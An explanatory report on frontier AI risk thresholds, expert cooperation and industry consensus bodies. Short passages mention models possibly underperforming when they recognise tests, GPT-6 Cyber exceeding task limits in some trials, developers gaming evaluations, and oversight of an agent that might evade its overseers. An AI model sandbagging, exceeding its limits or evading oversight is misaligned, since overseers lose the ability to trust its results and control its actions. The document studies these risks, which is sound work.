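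That comparison makes the difference look larger than it was. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a group of organisations that protect important software, and Jackson and colleagues note that a separate Anthropic document has risk tiers for cyberattacks. But the company's main policy had no threshold that would have prevented it from releasing Mythos to everyone, so outsiders had to rely on its judgement at the time.

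The wording also changes quickly. Two months before Anterola and colleagues published their paper, Anthropic replaced version 3.2 of its safety framework, the latest version they had examined. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list new thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework that month.

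OpenAI's Critical threshold, which had no equivalent at the other two companies, has since started to affect releases. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the threshold. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that in November the company rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. A Russian news report on the release, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, gives a definition of Critical that closely matches part of OpenAI's 2025 wording.

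### Cyberattacks: one completed attack

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which companies could make stricter. For cyberattacks, they use the simulated company network on which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were compared. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built this test, a 32-step attack. A model would cross the lowest threshold, and need stronger safeguards, once it could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero.

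The rule has to specify how much computation the model may use. This budget is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Increasing it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit. A model that fails with a small budget may therefore succeed for an attacker who uses a larger one. Anterola and colleagues set the budget at 100 million tokens and want the number of attempts fixed beforehand.

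To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success is always enough to put the lower end above zero. Unlucky runs are also a problem, since a model that completes the attack 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. More attempts would help, as would requiring the lower end to exceed some positive figure, such as 5%.

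A bigger weakness is that the threshold doesn't follow from the harm calculation. The researchers estimate that a publicly available model that never completes the attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. That is about 50 times the $1 billion they use for comparison, so if $1 billion were the limit, much weaker models would need safeguards too.

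Anterola and colleagues say their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, because going from no completed attacks to some is an important change in itself. That is a reasonable argument for the test, but they still haven't fully translated a risk limit into a capability threshold.

### Biology: no threshold yet

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are fairly similar. Anthropic's covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds, OpenAI's covers help for novices, and Google DeepMind's covers people with low to medium resources. But similarly worded thresholds can still be hard to apply. Anthropic acknowledged that, under a literal reading, many models would already cross its upper threshold, which covers novel weapons, and said it would probably revise the wording.

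Anterola and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of success by dividing an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. They multiply the probabilities of success for stages that the attacker has to complete in sequence. If attackers previously succeeded at planning half the time, an AI model that made success at that stage certain would at most double their overall chance, and most would still fail at the physical work.

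An attacker can complete some stages in more than one way, though. If there are two independent ways to obtain materials, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. An analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the risk. Automated laboratories and AI design tools may also weaken the barriers at the later stages.

Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already score highly. The trials closest to a complete attack come from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 in these trials and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the rise and fall may both be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised that it was being tested and performed worse.

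Anterola and colleagues conclude that they can describe a suitable threshold but cannot apply it. A model would cross the threshold if experts estimated, taking their uncertainty into account, that the model at least doubled an attacker's chance of success by helping with the stages that now stop most attackers. Applying the threshold would require estimates for each stage, which nobody has published.

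### AI research: a limit on speed

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead. OpenAI's 2025 threshold concerns AI that makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy specifies twice the normal rate of progress over a year, where automation is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind refers only to a substantial acceleration.

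OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the normal speed for "several months", and Anthropic's is double the normal speed for a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to 12 months of extra progress, with 15 months' worth made in three months under OpenAI's threshold and 24 months' worth made in a year under Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues chose five times the trend for at least three months as the common minimum. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

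The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview did not cross this threshold. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is about 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier rate of about 16.4. The estimate relies on scores that the researchers read from a chart and that Anthropic had calculated with its own selection of tests.

The two thresholds differ more than the arithmetic suggests. A company could progress at 2.7 times the trend for years without crossing the common threshold, but it would exceed Anthropic's doubled rate within a year. The common threshold also detects an acceleration only after it has happened, when the company already has a model that may speed up its research further.

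Anterola and colleagues consider the threshold for AI research ready to use, the cyber threshold preliminary and the biological one not yet possible. But the AI research threshold seems ready partly because it doesn't require anyone to estimate harm. It reflects what three companies had already written and includes no independent judgement of how much acceleration is safe.

### What only domain specialists can supply

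AI researchers can supply only some of the numbers in the harm formula. Anterola and colleagues list the kinds of people best placed to provide or challenge much of the evidence. Applied to each part of the formula, the division of work looks roughly like this:

| Input | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Domain specialists only, such as threat-intelligence analysts and organisations that record attacks |
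| Success rate without AI | Domain specialists only, such as investigators of break-ins, or biosecurity experts |
| Harm per success | Domain specialists only, such as economists who study cybercrime, or epidemiologists |
| The model's test results | AI researchers and testing organisations |
| Success rate with AI | AI researchers and domain specialists together |
| Release multiplier | Developers, with independent auditors of identity checks, monitoring and security |

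The success rate with AI is the hardest to assign, because someone has to judge how a test result relates to a real attack. Anterola and colleagues have two estimates for attacks on large companies: 60% from the simulated network, and 8.4% from multiplying the probabilities for each step of an attack, taken from the SaferAI study of ransomware against small companies. Their totals use 60%. With 8.4%, the $12 billion for ransomware against large companies would fall to about $1.7 billion. AI researchers can run the simulation again, but people who investigate real break-ins can better judge which estimate is more realistic.

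Governments hold some of this information and can't always share it. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence on who wants to carry out attacks and where society is vulnerable. A company that sets its threshold alone may have to guess how many attacks will be attempted, even if a security agency has a much better estimate.

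### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to combine these kinds of evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities that affect one another, with probabilities for each connection. When analysts get new evidence about one quantity, they can calculate how it changes their estimates of the others.

Suppose analysts think there is a 40% chance that a new model would greatly help phishing gangs, who trick people into revealing passwords. A model that would help them has an 80% chance of passing a certain writing test, and any other model has a 20% chance. The new model passes:

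probability that it would greatly help = (0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%

If phishing campaigns succeed 6% of the time with a helpful model and 2% of the time otherwise, the expected success rate rises from 3.6% before the test to 4.9% after it. A threshold of 4.5% would now require safeguards. If companies later report no increase in successful phishing, the analysts can lower the estimate.

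Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold. Their method makes the uncertainty visible and suits a threat that keeps changing, but it requires more numbers than a simple multiplication. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no factors, analysts need a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, unless they make simplifying assumptions. Experts would have to estimate many of these probabilities.

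### Are the numbers good enough to use?

An obvious objection to these methods is that they turn guesses into official-looking figures. Anterola and colleagues openly say that they chose most of the inputs themselves and adjusted the ten types of attack to make the total come to $500 billion. They also compare a yearly total, made up mostly of many small crimes, with a $1 billion figure that the law applies to a single incident.

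They reply that some conclusions hold despite large errors. Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and even at the bottom of that range their method gives $13.6 billion of added harm from public access. The calculation also leaves out the help AI gives to defenders, which may be considerable. According to Help Net Security, organisations using Claude Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified security flaws in their systems between April and July 2026. But even if defenders used AI to cancel out all the extra phishing, fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small companies, about $18 billion of added harm would remain.

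This reply is only partly convincing. The researchers varied the total cost of cybercrime, but not their assumption that AI would increase the number of attempts by between 2% and 20%, depending on the type of attack. No measurement supports those percentages. The result would fall to $1 billion only if they were about 68 times too high. That seems unlikely for phishing but is harder to judge for rarer attacks.

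A single figure can also hide how uncertain a result is. In the earlier invented example, suppose the number of attempts ranges from 500 to 2,000, the success rate with AI from 2% to 4%, and the harm per success from $5 million to $20 million. With restricted access, the added harm could then be from about $6 million to $300 million. The original estimate of $50 million was below the $100 million limit, but this range extends well above it. A regulator that puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer could require safeguards unless at least 90% of plausible estimates fall below the limit.

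A capability threshold set without numbers still rests on guesses about how many people would misuse a model and how often they would succeed. Specialists can correct those guesses only if someone writes them down, which is the case for using numbers even when they are uncertain. This is a good argument for publishing the calculation, but a much weaker one for letting the result alone decide whether to release a model.

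### When developers aim for the test

Once a model's release depends on a test, the company has a reason to do well on that particular test. It might train the model to refuse the test's exact tasks while leaving the dangerous ability intact. If the threshold is based on the speed of progress, the company could delay announcing a model to make progress appear slower. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits create a similar temptation to produce low estimates of risk. They suggest having each assessor estimate only one stage of an attack, which makes it harder to steer the final estimate.

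Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Insider reports that OpenAI still worries about this and tries to make its tests resemble real conditions. In one of these tests, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded the limits of its task in fewer than 1% of trials, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. The lower rate could reflect better behaviour, or the newer model could be better at detecting the test.

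Outside testers can reduce these problems by keeping some tasks secret, using several different tests and choosing the conditions themselves. Anterola and colleagues add that a good test should be relevant to real harm, confirmed by independent groups and too hard for current models to pass. They rejected Cybench because the best models now solve about 93% of it. SaferAI had published its pilot study based on Cybench as recently as March 2025.

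A regulator can keep the same risk limit while replacing the tests, but each new test needs another group of specialists to judge how its results relate to real harm. If tests become outdated within a year or two, developers and regulators will need a standing panel of these specialists.

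## How AI researchers and safety engineers work together

AI researchers and safety engineers have worked together longest on AI components in aircraft and nuclear plants, but that work doesn't set thresholds for frontier AI. Their cooperation on frontier models is newer and mostly consists of specialists helping a developer with particular tests.

### Machine learning in aircraft

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, have run a joint committee on machine learning (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE) since 2019. Its several hundred members come from aircraft makers, software firms, regulators and universities. Their task is to find a way to certify neural networks for jobs where a mistake could endanger the aircraft.

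The committee's first major publication, in 2021, listed the problems. Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, engineers trace the code back to written requirements. If an alarm must sound below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the lines of code that sound it. A neural network has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training.

Mathematical proof is practical only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Levy and Perl describe tests on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system with networks of 300 neurons. Researchers took hours to calculate exactly how often small changes to the input would produce a wrong answer. An estimate from random samples took under 16 minutes and differed by less than 1%. Larger networks need sampling, and its accuracy depends on how the samples are chosen.

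The committee has since been drafting a standard for the evidence a manufacturer should produce at each stage, from collecting the training data to monitoring the finished component. The first version covers only networks that stop learning before installation. The standard was still a draft in 2025, after six years of work.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked on the same problem with companies. In 2020 it published a study with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up developing a camera system to guide aircraft to a runway. Under EASA's approach, the manufacturer first states the conditions in which the component has to work. For a runway camera, these might be daylight, a paved runway and at least five kilometres of visibility. The manufacturer then shows that its data cover those conditions and adds a monitor that warns the crew when the aircraft leaves them.

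EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed rules on AI and invited comments until February 2026. A developer of frontier AI could follow EASA's approach for a single product, such as a tool that summarises maintenance logs, but couldn't list the conditions of use for the underlying model.

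### AI in nuclear plants and power grids

In a pilot that ended in 2023, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and Environment Agency discussed two possible uses of AI with operators and AI specialists: judging whether reactor parts were still sound, and controlling robots that handle radioactive material in sealed spaces. No licence depended on the outcome, which probably made it easier for participants to admit what they didn't know.

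In September 2024 the British nuclear regulator published a joint paper with its American and Canadian counterparts. The three regulators recommend considering how serious the consequences of an AI failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement. A program that searches old inspection reports would need little scrutiny, while one that adjusts a reactor would need a great deal. The paper sets out principles, and each country keeps its own rules.

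Engineers can't yet calculate a trustworthy failure rate for most AI components, so the regulators advise building on established safety engineering. For example, a plant might keep a conventional shutdown system that works even if the AI misreads every sensor, so the designer needs much less confidence in the AI. Frontier developers can apply this idea by assuming that a model will sometimes misbehave and restricting what it can access.

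Engineers who run electricity grids have also gained a place to test AI. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a platform built by the US Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Utilities, equipment vendors and researchers can upload a model, attack it, measure how easily it leaks information or can be manipulated, and compare it with other models on the same tests. The platform helps a utility choose a model for its own operations, a narrower decision than whether a developer should release the model.

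### Specialists in developers' own tests

AI developers need outside specialists most where they can't judge a model's answers themselves. For example, AI company staff can't look up much of the information they would need to tell whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, because it is classified.

In April 2024, specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. They later helped the company develop a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations. The NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from harmless questions about reactors or nuclear medicine, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. To protect users' privacy, they tested it on hundreds of artificial conversations. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the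 classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful conversations and none of the harmless ones.

The classifier raised no false alarms on the harmless test conversations, but there were so few of them that this is weak evidence of its accuracy. If there were 150, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2%. In real use, the classifier did raise false alarms when news from the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic resolved these by reviewing the flagged conversations together with related ones.

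This is a good example of dividing work by expertise. The nuclear specialists said what was dangerous, and the AI researchers worked out how to detect it. They agreed on a filter for conversations, but a threshold would also have to specify which capabilities a model must have before the company needs such a filter.

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of whether GPT-4 helps people with tasks related to making a biological threat. Working with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, it recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Experts marked the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. On average, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

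The biologists could set realistic tasks and mark the answers, but nobody had decided how large an improvement would be too much. OpenAI said that researchers needed to work out what level of performance would meaningfully increase risk. That July it announced a further project with Los Alamos National Laboratory to test whether a model that can see and speak helps people with practical laboratory work.

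In all these projects, the developer controls access to the model and decides what to do about the results. The specialists can warn the developer, but they can't stop a release.

### Safety cases as a common document

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, gives AI researchers and safety engineers something specific to criticise. In the 1990s, Tim Kelly at the University of York developed a notation that lays out a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In 2021, York researchers published AMLAS, a step-by-step method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine learning component, such as a car's pedestrian detector. In 2025, a York team proposed an approach that also covers frontier AI. It connects the argument about the model to arguments about the system around it and about who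 benefits and who bears the risk.

In November 2024 Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl, Jonas Schuett and colleagues, some of them at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, published a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add much risk of cyberattacks. In simplified form, the argument has four steps:

1. Experts have identified the main ways in which the model could help an attacker.
2. For each of these, testers have chosen tasks that are no harder than the real attack.
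3. The testers have made a serious effort to get the model to complete the tasks.
4. The model has failed.

A security specialist might reject the first step because it leaves out a common kind of attack. An AI researcher might reject the third step after showing that the model succeeds when it has better tools. Either objection would undermine the conclusion, and neither person has to master the other's field to raise it. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the template does not specify this.

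Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote and approved its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. AI developers under pressure to release a model could make the same mistake, which is a strong reason to have outsiders review the safety case before the developer announces a launch date.

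### Different meanings of safety and failure

The two professions often use the same word differently. Usage varies within each field, but these differences are common:

| Word | In AI research | In safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The model behaves as intended and refuses harmful requests | People face no unacceptable risk from the whole system |
| Failure | A wrong or harmful output, including one that an attacker provokes | A part stops doing what its specification requires |
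| Validation | Checking a model on data kept out of training, often to adjust it | Confirming that a system meets the needs it was built for |

Confusion over what counts as a "failure" can hide a serious danger. Levy and Perl write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been blamed on a failure of software certified under DO-178. This can be true even though the MCAS software contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes. MCAS did what its specification required when it pushed the nose down, but the specification was wrong for the situation.

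If a chatbot gives a burglar clear and accurate instructions for disabling an alarm, a reliability engineer could say that nothing has failed, while an AI safety researcher would call it an obvious failure. If the two agreed to limit "failures" to one in a million conversations, they would have different limits in mind.

Engineering standards define "risk" in different ways. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the first definition, losing customers to a competitor is a risk that a company may weigh against the danger to the public. Ziosi and colleagues use the second for frontier AI, and anyone drafting a shared threshold would be wise to do the same.

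### Testing a model or assessing a system

AI researchers usually test a model, while safety engineers assess the model along with its users, equipment and procedures. Suppose a company gives an AI agent permission to delete old customer records. The agent may score very well on a test of following instructions and still wipe a live database because an employee gave it the wrong folder. If nobody made a backup, the data is lost. Testing only the model would miss these risks, but a safety engineer would probably start by asking whether there was a backup.

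Engineers can be too optimistic about a model because they are used to parts that respond in much the same way each time. In research cited by Levy and Perl, trivial changes to the format of a harmful request caused leading language models to switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. An engineer who treated a single test result as a fixed property of the model, like the strength of a bolt, could badly misjudge the risk.

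Safety engineers have methods that might help close the gap. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part or step could fail and rank these failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts from the losses people want to prevent. Analysts then look for commands that could cause those losses even when every part works. In the example above, "delete the folder" is a valid command that becomes unsafe when there is no backup.

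For a study published in 2023, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry about how they handled social and ethical risks and what they thought of two safety engineering methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA). The participants' practices were often improvised, and many thought the two methods would add useful structure. They also expected such slow, careful work to be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry, where teams may have little time or reward for it.

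This early evidence covers only the AI side. Rismani's team interviewed AI practitioners before the release of ChatGPT, and asked mainly about harms such as discrimination rather than catastrophes. The team asked how practitioners would feel about engineering methods, but didn't ask reactor or aircraft engineers what it is like to work with AI companies.

Later studies have mostly tried out the methods. Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to image generators, and found hazards in how people develop and use them as well as in the models. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that might try to evade its overseers. He used it to look systematically for ways the oversight could fail. Both studies suggest that the methods can produce useful questions about AI, but neither measured whether teams that used them had fewer accidents.

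AI governance researchers have borrowed a lot from safety engineering but may not have involved many safety engineers. The 16 organisations listed as affiliations in Ziosi and colleagues' review of risk management are mostly universities and AI policy groups. None is an aircraft maker, a nuclear operator or a regulator, although some contributors may have worked for one. Ziosi and colleagues also say that applications of system safety engineering to frontier AI remain comparatively limited.

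AI researchers and safety engineers are used to working at different speeds, which makes cooperation harder. An aircraft certifier expects the design to stay fixed after approval, and reviews any significant changes. An AI developer may release a new version before a committee has finished reviewing the last one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practice from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing much of the work before the final training run. Engineers could then agree on the hazards, limits and required safeguards while the developer is still planning. At the end they would only need to examine the test results, although they might have to redo parts of the analysis if the model had unexpected abilities.

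### A common hazard scale

In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a document from November 2026, would give government specialists a much larger role. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. Together they would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The document has no named sponsor, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has.

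The agencies would also test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies with the most advanced models, have full access to their facilities and models, and check the safeguards during development. This access would address the main weakness of the specialist projects above, which is that the developer decides who sees what.

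The proposal has two precedents. The first is the Energy Department's system for sorting its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, depending on whether a release could seriously harm people beyond the site, elsewhere on the site, or only close to the material. Managers start with the quantity of each radioactive substance. Under the department's 1992 standard, 900 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in the middle category. Managers assess the hazard as if the protections had failed, so they can't place a facility in a lower category because it has a better filter.

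An AI scale could follow the same rule by rating each model without its safeguards. Developers could then not give a dangerous model a low rating just because it usually refuses harmful requests. Managers can weigh plutonium, but nobody has an equally direct way to measure how much a model would help an attacker.

Biosafety levels, the other precedent, depend on the work as well as the organism. American laboratories could run routine tests for the virus that causes COVID-19 at level 2, but needed level 3 to grow it. An AI scale might similarly give a model a higher level when it can control laboratory equipment than when it can only answer questions. Anthropic borrowed from biosafety levels for its own policy in 2023, but a government scale would apply the same levels to every company.

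Six months is enough to develop a provisional scale, but probably not one that engineers would trust the way they trust aviation standards. The evidence also differs greatly between hazards. Participants in the OECD session in Paris warned against applying the same standard to every danger, since cybercrime is well established and the risks from autonomous AI are newer. Health agencies know a lot about pathogens, and intelligence agencies about attackers, but no agency has comparable experience with an AI system that escapes control. A "level 3" for loss of control could therefore rest on much weaker evidence than a "level 3" for biological weapons.

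The proposal also doesn't state a role for developers, outside academics or the public in setting the levels. The agencies would still need developers' test results, and publishing the scale would at least let outsiders criticise it afterwards.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by early August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation therefore could not check whether its tests reflected good practice.

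Other American proposals would divide the work differently. One in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, which include many of the national laboratories, to assess the standards used to evaluate frontier AI. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" in the government's scheme, which currently has none.

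A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would put the National Security Agency in charge of reviewing AI models before release, under rules written by the Commerce Department with defence officials. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Reviewers would therefore need to have specialists and agreed tests ready before a model arrived.

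## Consensus bodies in hazardous industries and how well they worked

Before specialists can apply agreed tests to an AI model, developers, regulators and everyone else involved need a way to agree on those tests. Hazardous industries have tried several ways, most of which aim for consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important party, though some members may still dislike the result.

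American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions choose safety measures together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Governments agree on international standards for aviation through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and for food through the Codex Alimentarius Commission. In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency drafts a rule with the groups it will affect.

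| | Who takes part | What counts as agreement | What they share | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear operators | Decisions by a board of senior executives, mostly from the operators | Plant grades, among chief executives only; lessons, without the plant's name | Pressure from other operators, trouble with insurance, a report to the regulator |
| CAST | Government, airlines, manufacturers, unions | Consensus on a list of safety measures | Accident analyses; flight data, without the airline's name | Closer attention from inspectors |
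| ICAO | 193 governments | Two-thirds of a 36-member council, unless most governments object | Audit results and departures from the standards | They must declare the departure, and other countries may restrict their airlines |
| Codex | Governments, with industry and consumer groups as observers | Consensus, or a simple majority if that fails | Scientific assessments | They can keep their own rule but may face a trade dispute |
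| Negotiated rulemaking | A US agency and usually up to 25 representatives | Unanimity, unless the committee chooses another rule | Whatever members bring to public meetings | The agency writes the rule itself, and opponents can sue |

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to following strict government rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

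The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other operators for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. Inspectors watched staff work, including in simulators, and avoided checklists because these encourage people to tick boxes.

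INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly conference, its president reads out all the grades to the operators' chief executives in a private room. The head of a company with a grade 4 site has to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A grade 5 leads to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all guests, INPO congratulated only the grade 1 sites, which made up about 40% of the total.

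Better grades also lower a plant's premiums from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the plant owners jointly own. NEIL's staff may read the grades at INPO's office but don't receive copies. An owner that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and no owner had ever tried.

Peer pressure among nuclear operators has sometimes been too weak to fix safety problems. From December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on duty. The problems continued until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant in March 1987. INPO then helped force out the company's leaders, partly by passing damaging information to the NRC, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier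 AI.

In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, credits INPO with today's high levels of safety and calls its inspections far more intrusive than his own agency's. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Safety may also have improved because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Outsiders can't check whether plants with poor grades have more accidents, because INPO keeps the grades secret.

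INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had caught the damage.

Newer companies have been slower to join. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Some companies thought it was too early to commit, and a former NRC official suggested that newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that the company joined in July.

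The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and Nieh has justified the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The Peach Bottom case suggests this is risky. INPO was eventually able to remove the company's leaders because the NRC had closed the plant, and a weaker NRC would leave INPO with less leverage over careless operators.

### Joint safety teams in aviation

In 1996 two airliner crashes, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, killed 340 people in the United States. The following February, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, according to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007). Both that commission and one created by Congress wanted the FAA and the industry to work together to find and address the causes of accidents, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

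CAST split the work between two kinds of team. Analysis teams studied past accidents and listed what might have prevented each one. Implementation teams then chose the measures that seemed effective and practical. *Safer Skies*, an article from the American pilots' union ALPA, describes both kinds of team as joint efforts by government, unions and airlines. Because the airlines and unions helped choose the measures, they had less reason to resist them afterwards.

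The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) ranks hazards by "fatality risk", which counts each accident as the proportion of people on board who died. An accident that kills 30 of the 100 people on an aircraft counts as 0.3 of a full planeload. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) adds up 65 accidents to get 13.9 planeloads, and divides these among hazards such as loss of control in flight and flying a working aircraft into the ground. A rare hazard that kills everyone on board can therefore rank above a common one that most people survive. The ranking gives members with different interests a shared reason to work on one problem before another.

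Fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. Accounts differ on how much of the fall was due to CAST. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes all of it to CAST's safety measures, while a 2016 report by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

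NHTSA's version is more plausible. For example, pilots used to fly working aircraft into mountains in poor visibility, and modern terrain-warning equipment has greatly reduced the danger. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with this equipment working had ever crashed that way. CAST promoted the equipment, but the FAA also made it compulsory on airliners by 2005, so airlines would have installed it anyway.

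The choice of measure and years matters too. GAO reports that the FAA's original goal concerned the number of fatal accidents per flight hour, not fatality risk. In October 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the rate of fatal accidents had fallen by 65% in ten years, a large improvement but short of 80%. The campaign also began after an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely even without it. Large accidents are so rare that chance strongly affects the figures. From 2000 to 2022 the average was about 0.6 planeloads a year, so a single crash without survivors would equal more than a year and a half of average risk.

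CAST probably helped, but nobody has shown by how much. Outsiders could check its results against public accident records, which gave it at least one clear advantage over INPO.

Airlines later began to pool flight-recorder data and pilots' reports in a system called ASIAS. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes the airlines' names, so that nobody is punished for reporting a mistake. Participation is voluntary, but the FAA says its inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't.

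Sharing data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records showing that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years. According to SKYbrary, the older safety teams have since moved into a new organisation, partly to improve how they combine data and how senior people make decisions.

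### International standards with room for dissent

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, ICAO's council can adopt a safety standard with a two-thirds vote. A government that can't or won't comply has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Other governments can then decide whether to trust its airlines. The FAA, for example, stops airlines from starting new services to the United States if their home country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

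ICAO can therefore act without every government's agreement, and one government's refusal is visible but doesn't block the others. But governments have to report their own departures from its standards, and many have done so late or not at all.

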